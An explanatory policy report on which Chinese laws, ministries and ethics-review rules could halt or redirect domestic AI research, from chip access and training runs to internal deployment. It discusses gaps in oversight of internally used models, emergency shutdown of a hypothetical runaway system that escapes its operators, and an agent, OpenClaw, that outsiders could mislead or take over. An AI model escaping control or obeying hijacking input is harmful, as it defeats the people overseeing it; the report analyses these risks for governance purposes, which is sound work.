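# China's legal powers to direct or halt domestic AI research

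## What stopping AI research requires, and who in China can order it

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through general laws, ministry rules, technical standards and Communist Party instructions. It has no single AI statute, although the legislature has put one on its work plans. Officials can use these instruments to suspend a chatbot, refuse an export licence or inspect a company's data. Lawmakers wrote few of them with research in mind, and most take effect when a company releases a product, handles protected data, sends technology abroad or changes owners. Whether the state could use an instrument to stop laboratory research depends on its wording, which office holds it and when in a project it applies.

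An order can halt a lab's work by making the lab stop or forgo a project, a training run or a release. It can also direct the work, letting it continue but changing what the lab studies or which chips, data or partners it uses. For example, an order could require a company to train its next model on Huawei processors instead of Nvidia ones. Such an order can effectively halt the work without requiring it to stop, as when a lab may use only domestic chips and cannot get enough of them.

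### The stages of AI work

A large AI model begins as a project that somebody approves and pays for. The lab gathers data, obtains chips and hires staff. It then carries out the training run, which takes weeks or months of computation and produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever has the weights can run the model. The lab can then use the model internally, release it to the public or transfer it abroad. An order could therefore apply at any of eight points: project approval, data, chips, staff, the training run, internal use, public release and transfer abroad.

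Some of these stages are much easier to police than others. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat chips as the main point of intervention, since authorities that know where the hardware is can inspect it or shut it down. They rate tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as feasible with existing technology. No working prototype yet exists of a chip that can verify its own location. They also distinguish restrictions on training from those on post-training (further adjustment of a trained model) and inference (running a finished one). If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on new training runs comes too late, and authorities have to control how people run or modify the model instead.

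Chinese labs still did most of their frontier training (training of the most capable models) on Nvidia hardware that they reached through partners outside China, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference held in Shanghai in July. This makes a halt harder for Beijing to enforce, because Chinese officials cannot shut down a data centre in another country. They would have to order the company in China to stop and then check that it had obeyed.

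Internal use is the hardest stage to reach because it leaves few outward signs. A system that only employees use brings none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny by competitors that follow a public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds three weaknesses in American and European rules. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Assessments take place at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Regulators also cannot find out for themselves which systems exist, and only oversight could compel the information they need. American nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

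Their study does not cover China, but the main Chinese rules on chatbots and image generators explicitly leave a similar gap. Article 2 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws still apply inside a lab, and Article 7 of the Measures sets conditions on the training data of any company that does provide a public service. But a lab could build a powerful model and keep it in-house without ever going through the checks that apply before a public launch.

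That gap matters more as AI systems take over AI research. In automated AI research, AI systems do much of the work of designing, running and judging experiments inside the lab, before any release. American companies were already moving in this direction when Kwon and Casper wrote. Anthropic's chief executive had said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's had set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, also expects the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them. A government that waits for a release may therefore be acting on an older model while the lab uses a better one to build the next. A ban on large training runs alone would also miss some of this research, because finished models can keep running experiments. To cover that case, Barnett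 and colleagues include limits on inference among the powers that a halt may need.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

A Chinese official who wants to stop something needs a legal basis, and the rank of that basis determines how much the official may do. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), ranks the Constitution highest. Laws rank second, and are passed by the NPC at its yearly session or, more often, by its Standing Committee between sessions. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank third. Ministry rules and the local regulations of provinces and cities rank below those.

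The Legislation Law reserves some matters for laws alone, including crimes and punishments, restrictions on personal freedom, and the expropriation or requisition of private property. A ministry therefore could not use its own rules to make an unapproved training run a crime, provide for the detention of researchers or requisition a private lab's chips. Under Article 91, it also may not add to anyone's duties or its own powers without grounds in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order.

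On paper, that is a real limit on the agencies that write most of China's AI rules, but it is weaker when the State Council, China's cabinet, agrees with them, because its decision is a sufficient legal basis for their rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, points to the 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law, in which the legislature called on the state to strengthen AI ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. The new article sets no detailed duties for companies, but it gives ministries a general legal basis for later rules.

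New rules can take months or years. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the rules on recommendation algorithms to official alarm in 2017 over the news app Toutiao. Regulators signed the final text on the last day of 2021, after academics, journalists and technology companies had all influenced it. The generative AI rules went from public draft to final text in three months in 2023. The Standing Committee normally deliberates on a law at three meetings before voting, but since March 2023 it has been able to vote after one meeting in an "emergency situation". NPC Observer's commentary on that change, *NPC 2023* (2023), warned that the fast route means no public participation and less scrutiny by lawmakers, even for an entirely new law.

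Technical standards set out detailed requirements. Mandatory national standards, prefixed GB, bind companies in the areas they cover. Regulators often use recommended standards, prefixed GB/T, to judge whether a company has complied with the law, even though these standards are not binding.

Party documents are not part of this ranking, but they can outweigh much of what is in it. The Legislation Law itself puts lawmaking under the leadership of the Communist Party. Many Party instructions are never published, so a company may feel the effect of one without having a text to read or contest. Such instructions can even determine how ministries divide their work. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy but never announced it, according to Matt Sheehan's 2026 guide to the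 bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

### Who holds the powers

The table draws on Sheehan and on the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The last column lists the stages at which each body has the most direct control, though several have some influence at other stages.

| Body | Main powers over AI | Stages |
|---|---|---|
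| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Drafts and enforces most binding AI rules; runs algorithm filing and the security assessment of public services | Data, public release |
| NDRC | Coordinates AI policy; plans computing infrastructure; hosts the security review of foreign investment | Chips, data, transfer abroad |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards; leads on ethics review of AI projects | Project approval, chips |
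| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy and funding for national projects | Project approval |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls | Transfer abroad |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state-security enforcement; testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Staff, internal use |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing of cybercrime and of company network security | Internal use, public release |

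Party commissions sit above these bodies, and the CAC and MOST each serve as a commission's office. The ministries also compete with one another. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the CAC writing a draft alone and then bringing in other agencies as co-signatories, which secures their support and gives the CAC more means of enforcement. The law encourages this by requiring departments that share responsibility for a matter to issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. Seven bodies signed the generative AI measures, for example.

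None of the seven bodies in the table can both judge a frontier model's dangers and act on the result across all eight stages. The Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority, in Washington as well as in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that trains its own large models, probably has China's strongest testing skills. Yet Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it has any statutory power to demand access to another developer's unreleased model. The CAC can keep a service off the market, but it built its system mainly to control political content. An order to stop a whole line of research would probably need either several agencies acting together or an instruction from above them.

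Central bodies write most of the rules, and local governments do much of the day-to-day supervision. Provinces may also legislate on matters that no national law or State Council regulation yet covers, except those reserved for national laws, but later national rules override theirs. Cities below provincial rank may legislate on fewer subjects. Hangzhou, where the AI company DeepSeek is based, may pass local regulations only on subjects such as urban management, the environment, heritage and community governance, so a local regulation on model training there would have to come from Zhejiang province. Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces and have the broader provincial powers.

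Local leaders also have reasons to leave labs alone. Their superiors assess them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, and they compete to attract AI companies by offering office space and computing resources, according to Graylin and colleagues. A decision to close a successful lab is therefore more likely to come from the centre.

### The labs at issue

At the end of 2026 the best-known private developers are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Both plan to sell shares to the public. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026) reported that a state-backed AI fund obtained voting rights in DeepSeek's June funding round, while commercial investors got none. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* describes company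 records that list two state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the backers of DeepSeek's next round.

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, joining much larger listed model developers such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. A listed company would normally have to tell shareholders about an order that stopped an important product, which makes it harder to halt work quietly. A company still waiting to list needs approval from China's securities regulator, even for a listing in Hong Kong, which gives officials another way to put pressure on it. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence depend on government support, so officials can redirect their work through budgets and appointments without using regulatory powers.

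### Five questions for each instrument

Five questions show what any one instrument can do to these labs:

- Who may use it?
- What must that body show first?
- Which stage of AI work does it reach?
- How soon does it bite?
- What review follows, whether by a court, a higher agency or nobody?

Article 21, the penalty clause of the generative AI measures, grants a narrower power than it seems to. Where no higher law sets the penalty, the CAC and other competent departments can respond to a violation by warning the provider, criticising it publicly or ordering a correction by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the fault or if the case is serious, so a suspension can come soon after a violation, but not before one. The measures contain no appeal procedure, so the provider would have to rely on China's general law on challenging administrative decisions.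 A company whose service was suspended would have to take its chatbot offline, but Article 21 would not prevent it from training its next model.

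## The National Security Law and emergency powers

Officials who wanted to stop a model before its release would need a power that applies even when no service is offered to the public. The National Security Law, which the NPC Standing Committee passed on 1 July 2015, covers technology, companies and crises, but most of its 84 articles set goals, divide work among state bodies or place general duties on companies and citizens. The powers to close a site or take equipment are mainly in the Emergency Response Law and the National Defense Mobilization Law, and an ordinary training run would not trigger either of them.

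### What the National Security Law authorises

Article 2 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), which DigiChina provides in Chinese and English, defines national security as the absence of danger or threat to the political regime, sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustained economic and social development, and other major state interests. The Chinese text requires only a relative absence of danger, a qualifier that the English translation omits. Almost any serious risk from AI would fit this definition, from a cyberattack on the power grid to mass unemployment. So would the risk of China falling behind, because development is a protected interest. Article 24 directs the state to speed up the development of strategic high technologies under China's own control, and a lab could cite it against a halt.

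Articles 59 to 61 set up a system of security review. Under Article 59, the state reviews foreign investment, particular goods and key technologies, network and information technology products and services, construction projects that involve national security, and, as a catch-all, other major matters and activities that affect or may affect national security. A frontier training run could fall under the catch-all, and a large data centre might count as a construction project. The article does not name a reviewing office, set a deadline or list the possible outcomes. Under Article 60, central departments carry out reviews and enforce the results according to laws and administrative regulations, a phrase that leaves out ministry rules. Article 61 makes provinces responsible for review in their own territory.

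In practice the system depends on separate review regimes, such as those for foreign investment and data security. Neither covers whether a Chinese-owned lab should train a more capable model. A review of that question would need its own law or State Council regulation, with Article 59 as its mandate.

Articles 62 to 68 cover crises and distinguish them by severity. When a major event endangers national security, central departments and the affected localities start their emergency plans and take lawful control measures (Article 63). They follow the directions of the central leading body for national security, in practice the Party's Central National Security Commission. For especially grave events, the NPC, its Standing Committee or the State Council may decide on a state of emergency, a state of war or mobilisation (Article 64). The responsible bodies may then restrict the rights of citizens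 and organisations or add to their duties, within limits set by law or by the Standing Committee (Article 65).

Article 66 requires crisis measures to match the nature, degree and scope of the likely harm. When several measures are available, officials must choose the one that best protects the rights and interests of citizens and organisations. For example, if disconnecting a model from the internet removed the danger, officials would have no good grounds to close the whole company. Article 68 requires officials to lift the measures promptly once the threat has passed. The law does not specify a court or agency to hear a company's claim that a measure was excessive, although Article 82 lets organisations complain about unlawful conduct by officials.

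None of these provisions creates a standalone power to halt research. Articles 60, 63 and 65 all make action depend on some other law, regulation or decision. Article 13 makes violators liable "according to the law" but does not itself provide for fines, suspension or closure. Article 79 offers the best textual argument for a direct power, because it obliges companies to cooperate with departments that take security measures. A ministry could argue that a pause in training is such a measure. But the article presupposes that the department already has legal authority for the measure, and Article 43 forbids officials to exceed their powers. A company would therefore have the stronger legal argument for refusing, though it might still comply.

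The State Council is in a stronger position than any ministry because Article 37 lets it issue regulations, decisions and orders on national security, which give ministries enough legal basis to act. It could, for example, order developers to suspend training above a certain size and tell MIIT to enforce the order. This is probably the most direct way to impose a general halt outside an emergency, but seizing a private lab's chips would still require a law.

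### Duties to assist and the proposal on leaks

The National Security Law gives officials ways to investigate a lab. Article 77 obliges citizens and organisations to report signs of activity that harms national security, to supply evidence truthfully, and to give state security bodies, the police and the military the support they need. Article 42 confirms that state security bodies and the police may investigate, detain and arrest people as other laws provide. Investigators could use these provisions to question engineers about a model their company runs only internally.

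Article 81 provides for compensation, under "relevant State regulations", for property losses that result from supporting or assisting security work, but it sets no amount, deadline or procedure. It probably would not cover a halted lab. The main harm from a six-month pause would be lost time against competitors, which a company would struggle to present as a property loss.

The National Intelligence Law, which the Standing Committee passed in 2017 and amended in 2018, adds a similar duty. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law. Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far this duty extends. Murray Scot Tanner, an American defence analyst, argued in 2017 that the law moved citizens' obligations from defence to offence. Jeremy Daum of the website China Law Translate disputed such readings in 2024,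 arguing that Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Penalties apply only to those who obstruct intelligence work, and Article 11 suggests that this work mainly concerns harmful conduct with a foreign connection. Daum accepted, however, that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services.

For AI research, the dispute is mostly about access. An intelligence agency might rely on Article 7 to ask for a model's weights or for records of who used it. Under either reading, the duty to help gather intelligence does not include a power to stop a training run.

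Chinese officials have said they could make the theft or leak of proprietary AI model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, according to a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 summarised by RANE, a risk-intelligence company. The report covered meetings between officials and domestic AI companies about possible export restrictions or licences for advanced models. Officials also said they could restrict funding for AI start-ups.

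The National Security Law has no list of offences that officials could extend. A ministry notice could not create a new offence, so the Standing Committee would have to amend the law, or prosecutors would have to rely on offences in other statutes. Prosecutors might do so if the state classified a training method as a state secret, since Article 77 already obliges people to keep the state secrets they know. Either way, the risk of prosecution would apply to staff and to transfer abroad. An engineer who took training methods to a foreign employer could be prosecuted while the lab kept using the same methods.

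### Closing a lab under the Emergency Response Law

The Emergency Response Law contains the clearest closure powers. The legislature first passed it in 2007, and a revised version (full text in China CDC's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) took effect on 1 November 2024. Article 2 covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents that happen suddenly, cause or may cause serious social harm, and require an emergency response. The law mentions AI only in Article 56, as a tool for managing emergencies.

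An AI incident would therefore have to fit one of the four existing classes. A system that escaped its operators' control and damaged a power network could plausibly count as an accident. A model that helped somebody spread a pathogen could lead to a public health emergency. A training run that was going to plan would be much harder to classify, even if officials expected the finished model to be dangerous, because nothing sudden would have happened.

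Several articles could reach a lab or its data centre.

| Articles | When they apply | What governments may do |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Before an incident, at sites liable to cause a disaster, accident or health emergency | Register and inspect the hazard; order safety precautions |
| 67 | After a warning at one of the two highest levels | Close or restrict sites vulnerable to the emergency; take other preventive measures for which laws or rules provide |
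| 73 | After a natural disaster, accident or health emergency | Seal off dangerous sites; ban or limit the use of equipment; suspend business activities that could spread the harm |
| 74 | After a public security incident | Control buildings, equipment and electricity supply in a specified area |
| 12 and 76 | When the response urgently needs property | Requisition equipment and premises |
| 83 | When the response requires information | Require companies to supply it |

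Article 73 comes closest to a stop order for AI research. After an accident, the responsible government could prohibit a lab from using its servers or close the building that houses them. It could also suspend "production and business activities" that might worsen the harm, which would plausibly cover a company's training run. The phrase fits a university experiment less easily, but the power over equipment applies regardless of what the equipment is used for.

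Article 74 offers a cruder method, which is to cut off the electricity a data centre needs to train models. Lawmakers wrote the article with violent confrontations in mind, and it applies by area, so cutting power to stop one lab would also cut off its neighbours. That would be hard to justify under Article 10, which requires officials to prefer measures that best protect the rights of people and organisations and do less damage to others.

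Local governments at county level or above can also issue an alert when an accident is about to happen or has become more likely (Article 64). At the two highest alert levels, they can use the powers in Article 67. That article's closure clause covers places that the emergency may harm, such as a riverside site before a flood, rather than the source of the danger. To close a lab as the source, officials would have to rely on the general clause about other preventive measures. Article 33 would let them order precautions even earlier if they first treated the lab as a hazardous site.

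The response can begin within hours, because Article 17 requires the county government where an emergency occurs to act immediately and report upwards. A higher government takes over if the county cannot cope. The State Council, under the premier, handles the most serious emergencies and can set up a national command whose orders have the same force as the State Council's own (Articles 19 and 20). A district government could therefore legally close a data centre before the central government had made a decision, although it might prefer to wait for instructions.

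A separate power, in Articles 12 and 76, lets governments requisition equipment and premises for the emergency response. Officials could take over a cluster of chips to run a model that traces a spreading cyberattack. They would have a weaker case for seizing the chips only to keep the lab from using them, because the articles cover property that the response needs. Governments must return the property after use and pay fair and reasonable compensation for requisition, damage or loss. Officials who fail to return it or to compensate the owner face disciplinary action under Article 95.

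If a lab ignored an order, authorities would first instruct it to comply, and would impose administrative penalties only if its refusal had serious consequences (Article 98). Article 96 punishes companies whose failure to take required precautions leads to a significant emergency. Authorities can order them to stop operating, suspend or revoke their licences, and fine them between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases. For a company that can afford frontier training, an order to stop operating would be a far more serious penalty than the fine.

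Outside checks on emergency measures come late. Governments must promptly file their emergency orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at their own level, and report to it again when the response ends (Article 25). If emergency measures prevent lawsuits or administrative appeals from going ahead normally, the rules on suspending time limits and proceedings apply (Article 13). The government in charge must end its measures once it has controlled the threat (Article 86), but it may keep those it needs to prevent a recurrence.

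The older Emergency Response Law left companies exposed. In December 2021, the revision's drafters told the Standing Committee that the law's protections were not clear enough and that the lawful rights of organisations and individuals were easily infringed in practice (NPC Observer, *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*, 2024). The legislature passed the revision two and a half years later.

All these powers work best on sites and machines inside China. Sealing a lab's offices, for example, would not by itself stop a training run in a foreign data centre.

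### The state of emergency

If ordinary emergency measures cannot control the harm, Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law allows for a constitutional state of emergency. Articles 35 to 37 of the National Security Law restate who decides whether to impose one. The NPC Standing Committee decides for the whole country or an individual province, and China's president then declares it. The State Council decides for part of a province, so it could place Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, under a state of emergency on its own authority, but not all of Zhejiang province.

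China has no general statute on the state of emergency, so it is unclear what officials could do to a lab during one. In *紧急状态下行政程序法治化路径研究*, a study of administrative procedure in emergencies, 刘 and 潘 (2024) attribute several weaknesses to this gap: officials may follow due process in name only, procedural controls on their actions work badly, and those affected have difficulty starting proceedings afterwards. Article 103 leaves exceptional measures to existing laws or to separate provisions by the Standing Committee. The committee could write a ban on large training runs for that emergency and pass it through the fast-track procedure for urgent laws.

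The older Martial Law provides little basis for directing or halting AI research. Article 2 of CECC's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (1996) allows the state to impose martial law in an emergency that arises from turmoil, riots or serious disturbances. Mass unrest over AI could conceivably qualify, but a dangerous experiment that caused no unrest would not.

Declaring a state of emergency would also be a large step against a few companies. The drafters of the 2024 revision said the ordinary Emergency Response Law had provided an institutional guarantee for the fight against Covid-19. If that law could support measures that large, Beijing would seldom need a constitutional emergency to close a data centre after an accident. A constitutional emergency would be more useful against a danger that the ordinary law does not cover.

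### Requisition under the National Defense Mobilization Law

Defence mobilisation gives the state its broadest claim on private computers, though for a different purpose. The Standing Committee revised the National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, and the revision took effect on 1 October. Article 2, as published on the Party website 党建网 in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength in response to threats.

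Article 13 lists threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and development interests as grounds for mobilisation. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) treats this wider list as the key change in the revision. In principle, a foreign attempt to cut China off from advanced chips could count as a threat to its development interests and so allow mobilisation without a war.

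The normal procedure has four steps:

1. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose general or partial mobilisation.
2. The NPC Standing Committee decides.
3. The president issues the mobilisation order.
4. The State Council and the commission carry it out.

Article 14 also allows the State Council and the commission to act without waiting for the legislature's decision. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, they may take the necessary mobilisation measures at once and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

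Once mobilisation begins, officials can take a lab's computers. According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells research on Chinese firms, Chapter 10 of the law allows requisition of civilian facilities, equipment, vehicles and premises. The law exempts only personal necessities and the assets of care institutions. Privately owned AI servers are equipment and fall under neither exemption.

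Thorne (2024), testifying to a US congressional commission before the revision, described how requisition worked. The military drafts a request and submits it to the government, whose offices coordinate and issue requisition orders to the owners. The authorities pay compensation if they damage the property, alter it too much to return it in its original state, or cause the owner other direct economic harm. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) likewise provides fair compensation only for direct economic losses. Under this rule, a lab might recover the price of damaged servers, but probably not the value of the model it would have trained on them.

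The effect on research would depend on what the military wanted. It might take over a lab's cluster for its own models, which would halt the lab's training run, or leave the lab in place and have it work on military problems. Mobilisation suits either aim better than it suits a safety pause, because the government would have trouble showing that leaving requisitioned chips idle turned economic strength into defence strength.

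In peacetime, the law matters mainly because it lets the state collect information. Article 26 requires organisations surveyed for mobilisation potential to supply accurate information, and Article 7 provides for collecting data closely related to mobilisation. If officials included AI computing in these surveys, they would have a record of where the chips were, which they would also need if they later ordered a halt.

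Datenna reads the revision as bringing AI explicitly into the mobilisation system, but Article 8 refers only to advanced technologies and emerging fields. Datenna says Article 60 obliges organisations in listed sectors to perform defence tasks and to train for them in peacetime. The list includes telecommunications, network security and energy but does not name AI. A lab inside a telecom operator might therefore have peacetime duties that an independent developer would not.

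### AI in the national emergency plans

China added AI to its emergency system through plans and guidelines rather than statutes. In February 2025, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that the plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as matters for mass monitoring and prevention. They take this as a sign that the authorities have catastrophes in mind, not just faulty software. They define an AI catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

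The listing makes it easier for officials to treat an AI incident as an emergency and gives ministries a reason to prepare for one, but it creates no new power to close facilities. Under the Emergency Response Law, a plan assigns responsibilities and procedures to bodies that already have legal powers, so officials who wanted to seal a data centre would still have to rely on a provision such as Article 73.

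TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published draft emergency guidelines for generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, taken from an existing cybersecurity standard, and into four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and tampering with models. The Emergency Response Law also grades most emergencies on four levels, from common to especially serious.

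The guidelines follow the law's four phases, and Zhang and colleagues set out what they ask of service providers in each:

- **Prevention and preparedness:** invest in plans and resources before anything goes wrong.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** watch continuously for signs of an emergency, ideally with automatic real-time checks on a model's inputs and outputs.
- **Response and rescue:** act quickly to deal with the emergency.
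- **Recovery and reconstruction:** assess the response afterwards.

These are practice guidelines, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them. They also concern AI services, and a provider that monitors users' conversations may miss a system that does research inside the company. The incident grades rate how serious an event is after officials detect it, but they set no capability threshold at which a developer must stop training a model.

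Zhang and colleagues find the early phases the weakest. China already requires incident reporting, as well as security assessments before a public launch, but these rules deal mostly with content and ordinary security problems. They see few mechanisms for reducing catastrophic risk during research and development. Voluntary work has not made up for this. They cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

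The proposed remedy is for regulators to require frontier developers to adopt safety policies and test their models regularly. Each policy would name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. It would also commit the developer in advance to the safeguards it would apply if a model crossed a threshold. The proposal has acknowledged limits. It works best for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and it depends on good tests and on companies keeping their word.

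The existing system faced a small test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that outsiders could mislead the agent or take it over. In March, the national cyber emergency team warned that it might delete important emails and data after misunderstanding an instruction. Regulators also restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. According to Zhang and colleagues, officials relied on these warnings and restrictions, which came after the software was already popular.

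For a more serious emergency, Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending both internal and public access to a dangerous model and having computing providers cut off a runaway system's hardware. They would add the new safety requirements to the existing approval for public generative AI services. This would give regulators influence over developers that want to launch a product, and a developer's safety policy could also cover its later models, but a lab that never sought approval would not be covered.

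## Ethics review of AI research projects

China's ethics review rules may require a lab to submit its AI projects for review even if it never launches a public service. They govern research more directly than any of China's other written rules, because they apply before a project starts and allow reviewers to stop it later. But the first reviewer is normally a committee that the lab itself set up. If that committee approves a project that officials want to stop, the officials have to rely on weaker powers in other laws.

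### The legal basis

MIIT and nine other government departments published trial measures on the ethics review of AI on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They had adopted the measures on 20 March (Digital Policy Alert, *China*), and the measures took effect on publication. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) calls them the country's first dedicated regulations of this kind. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation.

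Article 1 bases the measures on the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), last revised in December 2021. Article 103 of that law requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics review. Article 107 bans research and development that endangers national security, public interests or human health, or violates scientific ethics. A dangerous training run could fall under that ban even if the lab never released the model.

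The other main basis is a set of trial measures from 2023, which apply to all the sciences and still govern anything the AI measures leave out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). MOST issued them with nine other bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, and with the agreement of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, according to the accompanying notice.

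Party backing gives the 2023 measures political weight, but their legal rank is low. MOST issued them as a notice, and under China's Administrative Penalty Law a document below the rank of a ministry rule cannot create penalties. The 2023 measures therefore leave punishment to other laws, as do the 2026 measures.

### From application to decision

The 2026 measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development (Article 2). They also cover any other project that requires AI ethics review under a law, State Council regulation or national provision. They set no threshold for computing power or model capability, so a small experiment could need review even if a much larger training run does not.

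The lab is the first to judge whether a project is covered. Under the 2023 measures, its ethics committee writes the method for assessing risk, and the project leader applies for review if an assessment finds the project within scope. The committee must have at least seven members, including outsiders and people with backgrounds in ethics and law. The lab must fund the committee and let it work independently. A lab without a suitable committee must use a service centre, which local authorities or ministries can set up at an existing institution and supervise.

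The application describes the project's aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses. The project leader must also submit a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow the ethics rules. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. To assess controllability, they ask whether the system can withstand extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation. The criteria do not specifically mention dangerous capabilities or systems that improve other AI systems.

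Under the 2023 measures, at least five ethics committee members must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. The committee can approve the project, approve it after changes or reject it. It could therefore direct the research by demanding different training data or a human check on an agent's actions, or halt the project before it began by rejecting it.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
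|---|---|---|
| First review | Lab's committee or service centre | 30 days, with extensions for complex cases |
| Objection by the applicant | The same committee or centre | 3 working days to object, then 7 for a new decision |
| Expert re-examination of a listed project | Panel organised by a province or ministry | 30 days |
| Follow-up of an ordinary project | Lab's committee or service centre | Generally at least every 12 months |
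| Follow-up of a listed project | Lab's committee or service centre | Generally at least every 6 months |
| Emergency review | Lab's committee or service centre | 72 hours; 36 hours for the stage before any expert re-examination |

The emergency track is meant for approving urgent research quickly, such as work on a tool that a hospital needs during an epidemic. It sets no deadline for stopping dangerous work. A listed project would wait about 60 days if both ordinary stages took the full time allowed. Low-risk projects, minor changes and routine follow-ups can receive a simplified review by two members.

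Article 17 requires the project leader to promptly report changes in ethical risk, and allows the committee or service centre to suspend or terminate a project already under way "where necessary". The article sets no standard of proof or waiting period, so a committee could order a suspension on the day it learned of a problem. But it could also miss the problem for months, because it would depend on the project leader to report anything unusual between yearly follow-ups, and an automated research system might run thousands of small experiments in that time.

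Geopolitechs compares the system to the ongoing regulation of drugs and medical research. The comparison fits the follow-up reviews, but a drug regulator decides whether a clinical trial may begin, while the Chinese state takes part in the initial approval of AI research only for projects on a short list.

### The re-examination list

Three kinds of AI project need a second review by outside experts:

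1. Systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
2. Models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness.
3. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health.

All three come almost unchanged from the seven-item list attached to the 2023 measures. The other four items concern biology and medicine, including gene editing of human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants. The 2026 measures therefore gave AI its own procedure without adding a new kind of AI research to the list.

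The lab applies for re-examination after its own committee has approved the project. Centrally owned companies, such as China Mobile, and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry. All others, such as DeepSeek in Zhejiang, apply to a department chosen by the provincial government. Under the 2023 measures, the panel must have at least five experts, none from the lab's committee, and two-thirds must agree. The lab's committee then issues the final decision, including any refusal, on the basis of the panel's opinion.

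周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, credited the 2023 measures with pioneering expert re-examination for research that carries larger ethical risks. The procedure also gives officials a record of each approved listed project, because the lab must register it on a national platform within 30 days and report on it every year. Officials receive no comparable record of unlisted research.

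Under Article 26, a project may skip re-examination if other rules already regulate the activity and include ethical requirements, as algorithm filing or the rules on generative AI may do. For a chatbot, this exception avoids a duplicate check, although the other check may come much later, when the company prepares to launch. A model for internal use only would not go through that later check, so its developer would have a weaker claim to the exception.

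MIIT and MOST, together with other relevant departments, can change the list whenever they see a need (Article 21). They do not have to go through the legislature, and the article does not require public consultation. The measures were published more than seven months after the August 2025 draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Adding to the list could be much quicker if the ministries agreed.

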